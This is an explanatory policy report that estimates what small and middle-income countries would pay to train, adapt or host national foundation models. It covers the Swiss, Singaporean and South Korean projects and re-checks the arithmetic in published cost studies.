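# Can small and middle-income states afford their own foundation models by 2030?

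## What counts as a country's own foundation model?

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on foundation models, as do many tools for translation, programming and office work. Companies in the United States and China have made virtually all of the top-ranked models, and about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI (the most capable models at a given date) is in those two countries. Those figures come from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a running survey by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Since 2023 dozens of other governments have started paying for models of their own, or for the data and computers behind them, usually under the name "sovereign AI".

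A country's "own model" can be trained from scratch or built on an existing one. Switzerland's Apertus and one version of Singapore's SEA-LION each have 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The Swiss team trained Apertus from scratch, using about 6 million hours of chip time. The Singaporean team started from Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, and used about 76,000 hours, roughly one-eightieth as much. Both figures come from a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compiled from the developers' published reports. A finance ministry therefore needs to know which kind of project it is considering before it can judge whether the country can afford it.

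### How developers make and run a model

Nearly all national projects involve language models. A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers gather and clean text, then split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pre-training, a cluster of chips processes trillions of tokens. At each step, the model predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. After weeks or months, the parameters encode grammar, facts and much else.

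The result is a base model, which continues text well but answers questions badly. In post-training, developers make it usable by training it further on examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program confirms are correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote, pre-training needs large amounts of data and computing, while post-training needs moderate computing and a lot of human labour. For a small language community, the labour may be the harder part, because people must write and judge the examples in a language such as Lao or Welsh.

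Then somebody has to host the model, which means keeping it on servers so that people can use it. Producing each answer, called inference, takes chip time, so this cost recurs daily and grows with the number of users. Newer "reasoning" models cost more per question because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. A state can leave hosting to others. TÜBİTAK, Türkiye's state research body, will release its BİLGE language models for download on December 11, 2026, for institutions to run and adapt on their own systems, and will not offer a live chat service, according to Anadolu's *Türk yapay zekası "BİLGE" 11 Aralık'ta halkın hizmetine sunulacak*. South Korea's government, by contrast, plans to start AI services on domestic models on December 15, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

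Parameters measure a model's size, and tokens measure the text that passes through it. Computing work has two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and researchers count training compute in FLOP. A GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit) in use for one hour, and cloud companies rent out compute by the GPU-hour. For a model in which every parameter works on every token, a common rule of thumb ties these together:

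training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is made up of roughly two operations per parameter as a token passes forward through the model, and about four as the error signal passes back to correct the parameters. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives around 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Swiss team used 6 million GPU-hours on 4,096 Nvidia H200 chips, which is two months of continuous work. Dividing the FLOP by the chip time gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second, a little under a third of the H200's rated speed. Moving data between chips, restarts and idle time probably explain most of the difference.

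Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training cost. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. Its developers report using 2.8 million GPU-hours to train it, less than half the Apertus figure, on about the same amount of text.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Developers of a proprietary model keep the weights and sell access through an API, a paid connection to their own servers. *Typhoon-S* (2026), a paper on adapting models to Thai, also distinguishes fully open models, such as the American OLMo 3, whose developers publish the training data and methods along with the weights. Most models called open-source are only open-weight, as Lu and colleagues point out, so a government that downloads one generally cannot find out exactly what data and methods were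 used to train it.

### Three routes and what the state controls on each

A state that wants a model under its own control can train one from scratch, adapt an open-weight model, or host a foreign model unchanged.

| | Train from scratch | Adapt an open-weight model | Host a foreign model unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The state chooses all of it | The state chooses the added data; the original mix is usually undisclosed | No say |
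| Language and values | Full say, within the limits of the data | Partial say | Only through instructions and documents that the state supplies at the time of use |
| Where the model runs, who uses it, who sees the logs | The state decides | The state decides | The state decides |
| The next version | The state trains again | A foreign developer must release a new base, then the state adapts again | A foreign developer must release it |
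| Example | Switzerland's Apertus | Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, on Llama | A ministry running Llama on its own servers |

Training from scratch means setting all of a model's parameters on one's own data. It also lets the state make early design choices, such as which tokenizer to use to split text into tokens. A tokenizer designed around English can split a Khmer word into many tokens, and each one takes chip time to process. Training from scratch does not make the state independent in hardware. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS counts, and CNAS researchers find it hard to envision any computing project outside China without American technology in the near term.

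Adapting an existing model covers fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted behaviour, and continued pre-training, which is further training on raw local text. The state fully controls the adapted weights and inherits the base model's general abilities, but it also inherits the base's weaknesses, which adaptation often fixes only in part. *Typhoon-S* reports that locally adapted models tend to know their region well, with good scores on Thai school exams for instance, but trail the leading models at following instructions, using tools and acting as agents. The supply of new open models to adapt is also uncertain. Pablo Chavez, a co-author of the CNAS survey, notes in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that Meta judged its newer Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba, which makes the popular Qwen base models,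 has signalled a more closed approach.

A state can host a foreign model unchanged, without doing any training. It decides where citizens' questions go, who may ask them and when the version changes. It can also give the model local knowledge through retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to each question. SkillsFuture Singapore, a government agency, uses a version of this method to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter. How much independence a state gains from hosting depends on who installs the system. Chinese firms such as Zhipu AI market packages of models and on-site hardware to governments as "sovereign" infrastructure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names Malaysia and Kenya among the countries that can host AI this way while remaining dependent on Chinese technology.

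A government's fourth option is to buy access to a model through an API, and for many purposes this is the sensible one. It is quick and needs almost no hardware. But the data leaves government networks, and the vendor can change the price, alter the system or suspend access. The rest of this report uses API access as the baseline that any national model must improve on.

People in the field disagree about what makes a model a country's own. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), on adding Welsh to a base model that lacked it, defines sovereign models as "developed or adapted under national oversight", which excludes models a country only hosts. According to CNAS, most governments care less about who developed a model than about being able to run, modify and govern it at home. *Thomson* (2026), on a family of models adapted from open-weight bases, sets a stricter test. It argues that capital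 is no longer the deciding factor, and that an institution has not achieved sovereignty if it can only host a model or fine-tune it narrowly. The institution also needs the skill to reshape the model to its own goals. The developers have an interest in this view because they adapt models themselves, and critics can reply that the original dependence on a foreign base remains. The developers answer that each generation can start from their own previous one, so the dependence fades. That holds only as long as their models keep up with others without a new foreign base.

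In this report, a "national model" is a foundation model that a government funds or sponsors for its own country, whether developers train it from scratch or adapt an existing one. Hosting a foreign model unchanged does not count, but it remains in the comparison because it provides part of the same control for much less money.

### Which countries

In this report, a small state has fewer than about 10 million people, whatever its income. Switzerland and Singapore are small and rich. The World Bank also classes Uruguay, another small state, as high-income, but its economy is roughly a tenth the size of Switzerland's. "Middle-income" follows the World Bank's lower-middle and upper-middle groups, which include large countries such as Brazil and Indonesia and poorer ones such as Ghana and Nepal. Brazil can spread the cost of a model over some 200 million people, while Nepal has about 30 million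 people, far lower incomes and far fewer engineers who have trained a large model.

India is classified as a lower-middle-income country but is atypical of the group, so its achievements are weak evidence of what Nepal could do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses India's large talent base and 1.4 billion citizens, and CNAS counts 11 sovereign AI projects there, more than in any other country. The Indian government launched another family of models, Chariot-1, on November 26, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

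This report includes the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) only for comparison. All three are rich and have populations above the 10 million cutoff, though the UAE is only just above it. The UAE is also an extreme case in spending, since it and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed.

### What "afford" means

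Lu and colleagues warn that published cost figures for models often cover only the final training run. The rest of development includes salaries in a very tight labour market, data collection, failed experiments and repairs. Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while pre-training the largest Llama 3 model. Development also includes testing, and the SEA-LION team had to build its own tests because there were no good ones for Lao or Khmer.

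After releasing a model, a government has to pay to host it and later to replace it. The big commercial providers replace their models within months to about a year, and users notice. A government that trains one model and stops will probably own something that few people want to use two years later. Here, then, a state can afford a model if it can pay the whole cost over several years, including staff, data, computing, hosting and successors, from a realistic public budget. That means money a science or digital ministry could plausibly get every year, against competing claims. The exact tests follow the cost estimates.

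### Why governments want one

Language is the easiest motive for officials to explain. Models perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data, and commercial developers have little reason to improve performance in Burmese. Culture is a related motive. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's SEA-LION team wanted, in part, to avoid a "West Coast American bias", and that Taiwan built its TAIDE model partly as a counterweight to Chinese models. It also lists industrial policy and a wish for more influence in international negotiations over AI rules as motives. The security motive is mostly to keep sensitive data and critical services out of foreign control.

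Fear of being cut off became much more concrete in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls, and access returned within about three weeks. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the first release of a new model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

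These motives call for different approaches. Adapting an existing model meets much of the need for language support. Secrecy requires only that the model run on servers the state controls, so an unmodified open-weight model is enough. Hosting a model also removes part of the risk of being cut off, because a developer cannot recall public weights. A ministry with its own copy can keep using it, though the model may fall behind newer ones. Training from scratch makes most sense for a government that expects open releases to stop or wants its own engineers to learn the whole process. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) attributes the growing number of from-scratch models to worry about losing foreign providers.

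### How many are trying

By June 2026 CNAS counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, excluding the United States and China, up from one project in January 2023. Governments started 41 of the projects in the first half of 2026, and ten countries joined the list for the first time: Ghana, Egypt, Nepal, Pakistan, Cambodia, the Philippines, Papua New Guinea, Uruguay, Paraguay and the Dominican Republic. CNAS describes all ten as lower- and middle-income economies. That description is loose for Uruguay, but the list has shifted toward poorer countries since 2023, when it consisted overwhelmingly of wealthy ones in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf.

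Only 32 percent of the projects in this total are models. Infrastructure such as data centres and computing clusters makes up 59 percent, and datasets make up 9 percent. In the first half of 2026, the infrastructure share of new projects reached 80 percent. Ghana, for example, launched a computing project. Forty percent of the countries back only one project of any kind.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) also sets a deliberately low bar for inclusion, so as not to confuse a country's wealth with its ambition. Its methodology memo requires at least $250,000 in public money for a model or dataset and $2 million for infrastructure. The index excludes ordinary purchases of API access but includes projects that a government has formally announced, even though some of them, according to the memo, may never materialise.

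CNAS counts 21 model projects that train from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. All lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Some are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and its version does that job better than Meta's Llama Scout.

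## What have national models cost so far?

Few governments publish a clear budget for a national model. Only three of the ten single-country projects in the table below have a dollar figure meant to cover the whole project, ranging from $7.4 million to about $52 million. South Korea's government has already tried a cheaper kind of project and now plans to put about $3.5 billion into trying to get close to the frontier. Nearly all the published figures exclude a large cost, usually time on a state-owned supercomputer or the salaries of university staff.

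The dollar figures for Singapore, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Sweden come from *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) and reflect what governments had disclosed by November 2024. The information on South Korea's A.X K1 comes from the CNAS index, and the information on India's Chariot-1 comes from IANS. The Pakistani row comes from The Express Tribune's *Urdu AI model Buraq to keep data at home* (2026), and the Mongolian row comes from a 2025 Bloomberg opinion column that Advisor Perspectives republished. "Comparator" marks a rich place with more than about 10 million people. A dash means there is no confirmed figure or detail.

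| Project | Route and size | Disclosed budget | Chips | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus, Switzerland (small, rich) | From scratch; 8 and 70 billion parameters | Over 10 million GPU-hours plus a cash grant, shared with other projects | 4,096 Nvidia GH200s on a state supercomputer | Released September 2025; version 1.5 in July 2026 |
| SEA-LION, Singapore (small, rich) | Version 1 from scratch, 3 to 7 billion; later versions adapted, up to 70 billion | About $52 million | Nvidia A100s on Amazon's cloud (version 1) | Launched 2023; version 3 in November 2024 |
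| TAIDE, Taiwan (comparator) | Adapted from Llama 2 and Llama 3 | $7.4 million | Nvidia H100s at the national computing centre | Launched 2023 |
| GPT-NL, Netherlands (comparator) | From scratch | About $15 million | Nvidia A100s and H100s on a national supercomputer | Unreleased in November 2024 |
| GPT-SW3, Sweden (comparator) | Some from scratch, some adapted from Llama 3 | About $560,000 from the government; the rest undisclosed | Nvidia A100s on the Berzelius supercomputer | Released by November 2024 |
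| A.X K1, South Korea (comparator) | From scratch; 519 billion parameters, 33 billion active | Undisclosed | Nvidia H200s that SK Telecom obtained itself | December 2025 |
| Amália, Portugal (comparator) | Built for European Portuguese | — | — | Launched by July 2026 |
| Chariot-1, India (middle-income) | From scratch; three sizes | — | — | November 2026 |
| Buraq, Pakistan (middle-income) | Trained on Urdu and regional languages | — | Government still buying capacity | Unfinished in October 2026 |
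| Egune, Mongolia (small, middle-income) | Latest model has 70 billion parameters | — | Nvidia chips, hard to get | First model 2023; latest 2025 |

The budgets of the three middle-income countries matter most here, but none is confirmed. The usable evidence comes from rich places, where engineers cost more but a suitable supercomputer often already existed. Egune may not count as a national model at all, because it is a private company and the Bloomberg column mentions no public money.

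### What the budgets leave out

The published budgets are a poor guide to how much computing a project did. Singapore's first SEA-LION models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the team trained them on 980 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, the largest took about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Apertus took roughly 160 times as much. The later 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION used about 76,000 GPU-hours. Even at $4 an hour, that would cost around $300,000, less than 1 percent of Singapore's $52 million. Most of the money presumably went to people, data, tests and experiments, and to the many other models in the family.

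Taiwan's $7.4 million looks low partly because its model builds on Llama, which Meta had already paid to train. The total also leaves out the cost of computing time if the national computing centre did not charge the project for using its H100s. The figures for GPT-NL, which used the Dutch supercomputer Snellius, and GPT-SW3, which used Sweden's Berzelius, may omit computing time in the same way. Sweden's disclosed $560,000 can only be a small part of the cost, since it would pay about five engineers for one year.

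Singapore trained version 1 on a commercial cloud, so its budget probably includes more of its computing costs than the others do, unless Amazon gave it a discount. In South Korea, two government agencies gave grants to the A.X K1 project, but SK Telecom, the telephone company that led it, obtained the chips itself. No public account of the project includes the cost of those chips.

Cost figures usually leave out hosting as well. When Apertus came out, Public AI offered to serve it to users abroad. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports an allocation of more than 115,000 GPU-hours, spread over 20 clusters in at least five countries. That is only enough to run about 13 GPUs for a year, but the Swiss training grant did not have to cover it.

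### What Apertus would cost at market prices

The Swiss team published enough about Apertus for an outsider to estimate its cost. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). EPFL's *Apertus* describes the funding as more than 10 million GPU-hours on the centre's Alps supercomputer, plus money from the ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities. A personal blog post, *apertus why fully open matters more* (2026), puts the cash at 20 million Swiss francs, about $23 million when the grant was made in December 2023. The post is a weak source, and the funding also supported research on other models, so the grant is a poor guide to what Apertus cost.

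The chip time is much better documented. The 6 million GPU-hours cited earlier cover only the main run of the 70-billion-parameter model. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, the project's technical report, call that figure an underestimate, because it ignores failures, downtime and a slow start. They also estimate that a team with a working setup could do the whole run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. That comes to 8.8 million GPU-hours, nearly half as much again. (The chips are GH200s, which join a GPU and an ordinary processor in one module, rather than H200s.)

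The hourly price has to be an assumption. DeepSeek used $2 per GPU-hour when it estimated the cost of its V3 model. A buyer who needs thousands of connected chips for three months could easily pay more, so the high case here is $4.

| Chip time counted | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main run only | 6 million | $12 million | $24 million |
| 90 days on 4,096 chips | 8.8 million | $18 million | $35 million |
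| The whole initial grant of chip time | 10 million | $20 million | $40 million |

The middle row is probably the fairest estimate of what a competent team would pay to repeat the run. The bottom row includes work on other models, but also some of the experiments and false starts that any first attempt needs.

Salaries are an additional cost. SATW's *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, reports that more than 100 scientists took part. If 100 of them each gave half a year, at a full cost of 120,000 francs a year per person, salaries would add 6 million francs, or about $7 million. Using the middle row, the total for the 70-billion-parameter model would be roughly $25 million to $45 million. The staff figure is a guess, but even doubling it changes the total less than the choice of hourly price does.

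SATW also puts the electricity for training at over a million francs. This fits the technical report, which estimates that the chips alone used 5 gigawatt-hours. At 0.20 francs per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about a million francs. A rental price already includes electricity, so adding this cost to the total would count it twice.

Switzerland did not pay that bill in cash because it already owned the Alps supercomputer. Alps has 10,752 GH200s, which could supply about 94 million GPU-hours a year running continuously. Using 4,096 of them for 90 days takes a little over 9 percent of that, which leaves less time for the climate scientists and physicists who share the machine.

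A country without such a machine has to rent one or build one. Chavez's figures for two European purchases suggest roughly what building costs. France spent about $44 million to add 1,456 H100 chips to Jean Zay, an existing supercomputer, or about $30,000 per chip. Denmark's new Gefion machine cost about $100 million for 1,528 H100s, or about $65,000 per chip, and a private foundation paid 85 percent of that. At those prices, 4,096 chips would cost between $120 million and $270 million. The owner could use them for other work for several years, so the whole sum is not the price of one model, but someone would still have to provide the money before training starts.

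The staff who run the supercomputer are another hidden cost. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes months of repairs. A Linux kernel bug that GPU driver calls could trigger frequently crashed nodes during long jobs. A faulty Nvidia compiler library made large jobs almost certain to fail at startup. Shared storage slowed training unpredictably until the engineers moved the data to faster drives. Preparing the training text also strained this storage, and other users temporarily lost some access to it. At one point, web crawling from inside the centre looked enough like a cyberattack that outside internet providers raised alerts.

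Nvidia staff and staff of HPE, which built the machine, co-wrote the paper. If a ministry rents chips from a commercial cloud, the provider does some of these repairs and includes the cost in the hourly rate. A ministry that buys its own cluster would probably need engineers who can do such repairs, and few countries have many of them. The Swiss engineers also temporarily moved extra nodes to the project to meet its release deadlines, which an outside customer might not be able to arrange.

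Spending also continued after the first release. EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* says the Swiss AI Initiative, the wider programme behind Apertus, has access to more than 20 million GPU-hours a year. More than 800 researchers take part in the programme, so Apertus gets only a share of those hours. At the same assumed prices, 20 million GPU-hours are worth $40 million to $80 million a year. That annual figure is probably a better guide to what a serious national programme uses than the cost of one training run. Switzerland's programme does not aim for the frontier, and CSCS (2026) quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, as saying that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

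### What South Korea plans to pay to approach the frontier

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry started the national AI foundation model project, a contest that gives teams chips and eliminates the weakest at each stage. The original target was about 95 percent of the leading models' performance. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the government has since acknowledged how much the field has changed, particularly after Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The contest continues, but it now aims to bring the models closer to widely used open-weight ones.

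The ministry then announced a second programme, due to start in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.49 billion). *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) lists the items in the budget request. The largest is 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips in the class of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin, or about $286,000 per chip. The chip alone is unlikely to cost that much, so the item presumably also covers servers, networking and other equipment.

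The second item is 800 billion won, about $590 million, for roughly one trillion tokens of high-quality training data. The Swiss team trained Apertus on 15 times as many tokens, all of them openly available text. South Korea plans to spend more on this data alone than any project in the table above has disclosed spending in total. Officials evidently think that free web text isn't enough to build a frontier model. Estimates that count only chips leave out the cost of data.

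The 4.7 trillion won also covers only part of the cost. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that participating companies must match the government's money. If they match it one for one, the total is about $7 billion. The state will invest by buying equity, possibly in a new company set up for the purpose, so it may get some of its money back. Separately, the ministry wants another 250 billion won, about $186 million, for hosting, to offer the whole population a chatbot and AI agents that run on domestic models.

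The goal of the spending is less clear. According to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026), it is a model on par with global frontier models. Nam describes a model that can compete with leading Chinese open-source models, which is probably an easier target. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", and urged the government to say how long it expects development to take. The plan's main weakness seems to be that the request covers a single budget year, while a country that reaches the frontier in 2027 would have to keep paying to stay there.

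Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University raised a related doubt in the same article. If the frontier programme works, companies and public agencies will probably use its model instead of the earlier contest winners' models, so the contest may end up as an expensive way to train engineers. That training may still be useful, since the ministry says it wants the contest's technology and talent to feed into the new programme, and the two finalists will be able to join it.

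The 4.7 trillion won is the government's proposal from September, and the final amount may differ. The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget, worth 825 trillion won, on December 2 (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026), and the parties agreed to cut the programmes of a new Future Fund by 6.4 trillion won (박, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*, 2026). The proposed sum is under 0.6 percent of South Korea's national budget, about 67 times Singapore's SEA-LION budget, and more than a tenth of Mongolia's annual economic output.

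### Where the disclosed money is

South Korea is unusual even among countries with AI programmes. CNAS finds that the ten largest spenders in its index account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed government investment in sovereign AI. Over 80 percent of the total is in the Middle East and East Asia. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, and that covers computing and data projects as well as models.

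These totals are shaky, though, as CNAS acknowledges in its footnotes. They combine announced plans, signals of intent, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't distinguish between them. Figures can also appear early in a project. Chavez's 2024 survey, for example, lists about $320 million for an upgrade of Brazil's Santos Dumont supercomputer, which the government had announced that July. Neither the hardware nor the supplier was settled at that point.

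The budgets also cover very different things. The CNAS index lists Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud at $3.54 billion, with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That would be up to $885,000 per chip, about thirty times what France paid per chip for Jean Zay, so most of the money must be for something else, perhaps years of cloud services. The University of Cape Town, by contrast, is setting up shared computing for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million. The project is part of a $78 million partnership, and CNAS warns against mistaking that figure for the project's budget. Its public funders are British and Canadian agencies, so even the smaller sum is weak evidence of what South Africa can pay.

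Missing budgets make the totals too low. CNAS gives no amount for A.X K1, and Chavez lists the budgets of Japan's Fugaku-LLM and the UAE's Falcon models as undisclosed but likely significant. Since announcements also inflate the totals, the 90 percent figure is best read as a rough indication of concentration. The gap is large enough that these errors probably don't change the picture for poorer countries, whose disclosed spending is mostly small or zero.

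### What the projects delivered, and who uses them

Most of the projects in the table have produced a model. Apertus 1.5, which CSCS announced on July 24, 2026, adds images and audio, and its developers promise regular updates over the coming years. Portugal had launched Amália by early July (Jungco, 2026, *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*). Chariot-1 is only days old and has no record of use yet. Its developers say that a shared alphabet for Indian scripts cuts the number of tokens in Indian text by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with OpenAI's tokenizer. If they are right, this lowers the cost of training and hosting.

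Pakistan is further behind. In October 2026 its IT minister said the government was still building Buraq and procuring the computing capacity for it. She also argued that governments should add AI last, after digital identity, payments and data exchange, and that those that skip these steps get "pilots that never scale". The Dutch team had not released GPT-NL by November 2024. South Korea's contest may be slipping slightly, since Nam reported in early October that the ministry would pick the two finalists by the end of the year, and six days later Lee gave the date as February.

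Outright cancellations are hard to find, but some governments have scaled back their original plans. Singapore trained version 1 of SEA-LION from scratch, then built version 2 on Llama and version 3 on Google's Gemma, all by November 2024. South Korea has dropped the 95 percent target for its original contest. Both governments kept the project's name but changed its goal, so a list of "delivered" models makes the record look better than it was.

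Evidence on use is thin. CSCS lists institutions that use Apertus but gives no user numbers. Besides Ticino's translation service, the list includes researchers at EPFL, who used Apertus as one of the bases for a family of open medical models. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs it on local hardware to prepare political items for a daily newsletter, and used it to build a tool that lets reporters search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Confidentiality or openness matters in most of these uses, but a good foreign open-weight model on the same hardware might have done nearly as well. CSCS doesn't compare the two.

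Egune is the only project here with a published user count. It had about 20,000 daily users in 2025 in Mongolia, a country of about 3.5 million people. ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users worldwide at the time. Egune's customers include Mongolia's second-largest commercial bank. Its founder, Badral Sanlig, said the first model wrote good Mongolian poetry but had almost no general knowledge, and that its 70-billion-parameter successor was better. He was still trying to work out how "to make profits, not losses".

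The Bloomberg column uses Egune to argue that national foundation models are a trap because they cost billions of dollars to build and the payoff is largely symbolic. It concludes that most countries would do better to build applications on models that others have trained. The cost claim is too strong. South Korea's current plans do call for spending on the order of billions, but Switzerland built a usable model from scratch for roughly $25 million to $45 million. The claim about payoff is harder to assess because, apart from Egune with its modest figure, none of these projects has a public user count.

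## What does it cost to train a model from scratch today?

Training a first model of about DeepSeek V3's size probably costs between $20 million and $155 million today, and a team that has never done it should plan for around $55 million. The cost of the final training run, which is the figure developers usually publish, makes up a quarter of that or less. Estimates for this run alone differ by a factor of almost four, mostly because they use different figures for how fast the chips work in practice.

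### From FLOP to dollars

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb given earlier, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only the 37 billion parameters the model activates for each token.

Then comes the speed of the chips. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so they reach only a fraction of that speed. Engineers call this fraction utilisation. The rest is arithmetic:

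GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (rated operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost of the run = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Denain and Wu (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI, use this formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pre-training. For DeepSeek V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that gives 2.6 million to 6.2 million GPU-hours.

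DeepSeek trained its V3 model relatively efficiently. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer documents, and 5,000 for post-training, or 2.788 million in all. At an assumed $2 an hour, this costs $5.576 million. The developers note that this excludes their earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure looks sound for what it covers, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), an independent paper, predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours from the model's published size.

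Applying the formula in reverse to other developers' reported figures gives the speed their chips achieved. The figures for Apertus and for Olmo 3.1, a fully open American model with 32 billion parameters, come from Lu and colleagues. All four teams used Nvidia chips with about the same rated speed.

| Run | FLOP by the rule of thumb | GPU-hours | Operations per chip per second | Share of rated speed |
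| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 (pre-training) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million | 340 trillion | 35% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 million | 290 trillion | 30% |
| Olmo 3.1 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.38 million | 240 trillion | 24% |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | about 2.6 million | 210 trillion | 21% |

So a state should expect a fifth to a third of the speed on the data sheet, and a first-time team may well do worse than any of these four.

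An hourly price of $2 to $4 per chip still seems reasonable. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted price for chips of the H100's generation at $1.60 in November 2026, and a buyer who needs a thousand or more connected chips for months will probably pay more. A final run at DeepSeek V3's scale would then cost roughly $5 million to $25 million.

### The Brazil and Mexico study

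*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this formula to assess whether two middle-income countries, Brazil and Mexico, could train a model of DeepSeek V3's scale, which it estimates at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The goal is a "strategically sufficient" model rather than a frontier one, good enough for schools, legal reasoning and public administration, and open to audit.

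In their scenarios, the government buys either H100 chips at $33,000 each or older A100s at $12,000, plus 30 percent for servers and networking, and trains for 90 or 150 days. Brazil charges a 16 percent import duty on the hardware and Mexico charges none. They checked each case against limits on spending, power and the number of chips. The spending limit is $52 million, taken from the first-year investment in a Mexican public internet programme. The power limit is 10 megawatts, though they treat 1 megawatt as the practical threshold because larger loads in a city often require permits and grid upgrades. The chip limit is 50,000, based on US export rules, and no scenario comes near it.

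The paper estimates a cost of $8 million to $14 million in the H100 scenarios and $19 million to $32 million in the A100 scenarios. Electricity never exceeds $0.4 million. The paper concludes that both countries can afford such a model, that the chip generation is the deciding factor, and that a government short of chips can train for longer instead.

The paper's numbers don't match its method. Its formula gives about 349 H100s for a 90-day run. At $33,000 each plus 30 percent, they cost $15.0 million before duty, or $17.4 million with Brazil's duty. The paper's cost table has about $13.8 million for both countries, with Brazil slightly cheaper than Mexico. Those entries match 60 percent utilisation and no duty for either country, but the text gives utilisation as 55.2 percent. The text also lists about 350 H100s for the 150-day run, which needs only 210. It describes longer schedules as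 saving energy, but fewer chips running for longer use the same number of GPU-hours, and the cost table shows the same electricity bill for 90 and 150 days.

These slips matter most for Brazil's 90-day A100 scenario, where the paper's formula gives about $40 million for hardware including duty, but its table lists $32 million. The assumed speed matters far more. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours for the model that the study takes as its benchmark, 3.7 times the roughly 0.75 million that 349 chips supply in 90 days.

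Most of this factor comes from the rated speed. Malagon and colleagues start from the H100's rating for 8-bit numbers, 2,000 trillion operations per second, which is twice its 16-bit rating. Multiplying that by 55.2 percent gives 1,104 trillion useful operations per second, more than the chip's entire 16-bit rating. DeepSeek did train partly with 8-bit numbers, but its later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), reports a measured speed of 385 trillion, or 39 percent of the 16-bit rating. The gain from 8-bit numbers is modest because chips spend much of their time on work other than 8-bit calculations. SK Telecom's engineers got about 11 percent more speed by switching to them.

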